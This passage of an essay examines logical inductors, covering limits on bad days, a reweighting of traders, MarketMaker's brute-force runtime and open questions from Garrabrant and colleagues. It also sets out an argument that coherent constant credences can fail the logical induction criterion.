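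The figures also depend heavily on k, the trader's place in the list. If the list orders programs by length, a trader with a 20-bit program may be around the millionth place, because about a million programs are shorter. The factor 2^k then has about 300,000 digits. Whoever builds the algorithm can put any trader first, which reduces the limit for gaps of 0.1 to 1,200 days, but only one trader can have that place.

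A change in the weights would help more. The proof works with any positive weights that keep the combination's total possible loss finite. Suppose the copy of trader k with budget b has a weight of

2^(−b) / (k × (k + 1))

instead of 2^(−k−b). The most that all the copies together can lose is still 2, and the reasoning behind the earlier limit now keeps the total of the squared gaps below 6 × k × (k + 1). For k = 20, gaps of 0.1 or more then occur on fewer than 252,000 days instead of 629 million. For the millionth trader the limit is about 600 trillion days, which is still enormous but can at least be written on one line.

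This reply changes what is being defended, because the limit applies to the algorithm and not to everything that satisfies the criterion. If someone ruins the algorithm's credences for the first billion days, it still satisfies the criterion but may have a billion more bad days. A defender who relies on the limit has to say that the reasoner's credences are acceptable because they come from this algorithm or one with a similar guarantee, and not just because the reasoner is a logical inductor.

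### How long a day takes

A limit on the number of bad days does not limit computing time, because each "day" lasts as long as the algorithm needs to set its prices. MarketMaker searches through lists of prices by brute force. With only ten sentences and prices in hundredths, there are about 10²⁰ lists, and each must be checked against up to 1,024 combinations of true and false. At a billion checks per second, checking every list against every combination would take more than three million years. The required precision also increases every day.

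Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". They did not try to make their algorithm fast, and say its running time depends on the order in which it lists the traders and the possible prices. They expect a trade-off between how long each day's computation takes and how many days the credences need to settle, but leave measuring it to others.

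Some of their other open questions also matter to someone who has to act today. A reasoner about to bet on p(7) would like to spend its time on A and B, but the algorithm provides no way to focus the computation on a particular sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a separate decision-making program that consults a partly trained logical inductor to find out which facts are related, and sometimes trains it further. They describe this idea as speculative.

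Garrabrant and colleagues also ask what a reasoner should think would follow if a mathematical claim were false. In 1993, a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves of an unexpected kind. Once the theorem is proved, supposing it false leads to a contradiction, from which anything follows. A logical inductor that has not yet seen a proof may well have sensible credences about such cases, but Garrabrant and colleagues have no theorem that guarantees it. The limit doesn't help, because the limit credence that Fermat's last theorem is false is 0.

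Logical inductors also give only a partial answer to the problem of old evidence, which Garber tried to solve in the case of Einstein's theory and Mercury's orbit. A logical inductor gets better at finding patterns in facts it already had, so old evidence can come to support a new idea. But it finds new ideas by going through every efficient method of detecting patterns, which explains little about how a scientist could invent a theory in a reasonable time.

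Garrabrant and colleagues think a cruder version might still be practical. It would cover a narrow field, use a small collection of very fast traders, and find roughly stable prices with standard approximation methods. They regard it as an empirical question whether this version would learn to respect logical patterns.

### Perfect credences that fail the test

The objection so far has been that the criterion accepts bad credences, but *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* argues that it also rejects good ones. Suppose a reasoner already knew a logical inductor's limit credences and announced them every day from day 1. These credences are coherent, yet an efficient trader could exploit them.

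Suppose the language has symbols for an endless series of coin tosses, and the deductive process never releases any of the results. For every m, 2^m sentences each describe a different sequence of results for the first m tosses. Exactly one of them is true, so their credences add up to 1, and at least one credence is 2^(−m) or less. The trader works through these sentences for every m, spending 1 each day on tickets for the next sentence and selling them back the day after for the same price.

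The trader never has more than 1 at risk. For ten tosses, some sentence has a price of 1/1,024 or less, so on one day the trader holds at least 1,024 tickets that cost 1 in all. In a plausible world where that sentence is true, it is 1,023 ahead. With more tosses, its best possible gain rises without limit, so it exploits the reasoner. (For sentences of pure arithmetic, the original example needs a repair, which a comment on the post supplies.)

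Against an actual logical inductor, the trader can't rely on reselling tickets at the price it paid. If it keeps finding cheap enough tickets, its total losses from reselling them must grow without limit.

This complicates the idea that the criterion is just a weaker ban on Dutch books. Coherent credences avoid every Dutch book, and this trader has no sure gain because it only gets its money back each morning. Its gains are unrealized, and they appear only on occasional days and in worlds that match a lucky series of guesses. The criterion is therefore more lenient than that ban about finite losses, but stricter about possible gains that never stop growing.

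The post suggests two ways to relax the definition of exploitation. One is to ignore unlimited gains unless they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability. If the constant credences are a logical inductor's limits, the credence in the opening tosses of any sequence a program can print stays above some positive number, however many tosses are included. The trader's gains are therefore unlimited only in worlds where the tosses follow a sequence no program can print, and it may be unreasonable to require protection in those worlds.

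The other suggestion is to require that the trader's net worth grow towards infinity and stay high, rather than jump up on occasional days. But the same comment sketches a trader that would pass this stricter test. It looks for a series of sentences where the credence that the first n are all true is at most 2^(−n). For each n, it spends 2^(−n) on a ticket that pays 1 if those n sentences are all true, and it keeps every ticket. It spends at most 1 in total, and if every sentence in the series is true, its wealth grows forever.

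This doesn't affect A and B, since the deductive process settles them and their limit credences are 1 and 0. But it counts against treating the criterion as a definition of rational credence, because a reasoner with all the limit credences from the start would fail it, while one that gives every sentence a credence of 0 on day 23 can pass it.

### What would settle the dispute

Part of the dispute is mathematical. The proof that there is no computable timetable covers all sentences, including those whose provability no program can decide. It doesn't rule out a timetable for a narrower class, such as the outputs of programs with known time limits. A logical inductor with a practical running time and a computable date for its last bad day about every such output would largely answer the complaint from Mercier and colleagues. A proof that no logical inductor can have such a timetable would greatly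 strengthen it. A trial of the cruder version would add empirical evidence by showing how often its credences were badly incoherent after an hour or a week of computation.

The rest of the dispute is about what justifies a credence. Suppose two reasoners both have credences of 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B on day 7. One got them from an algorithm with a low cap on its number of bad days. The other picked them at random and will keep doing so. Someone who thinks the two are equally irrational today is judging only the credences, so no theorem about later days could change the verdict. But if the first reasoner is doing better, then a good method can at least partly excuse an incoherent result. Anyone who takes this view needs to know how good the method is after seven days, and they cannot infer that from a guarantee about the limit.
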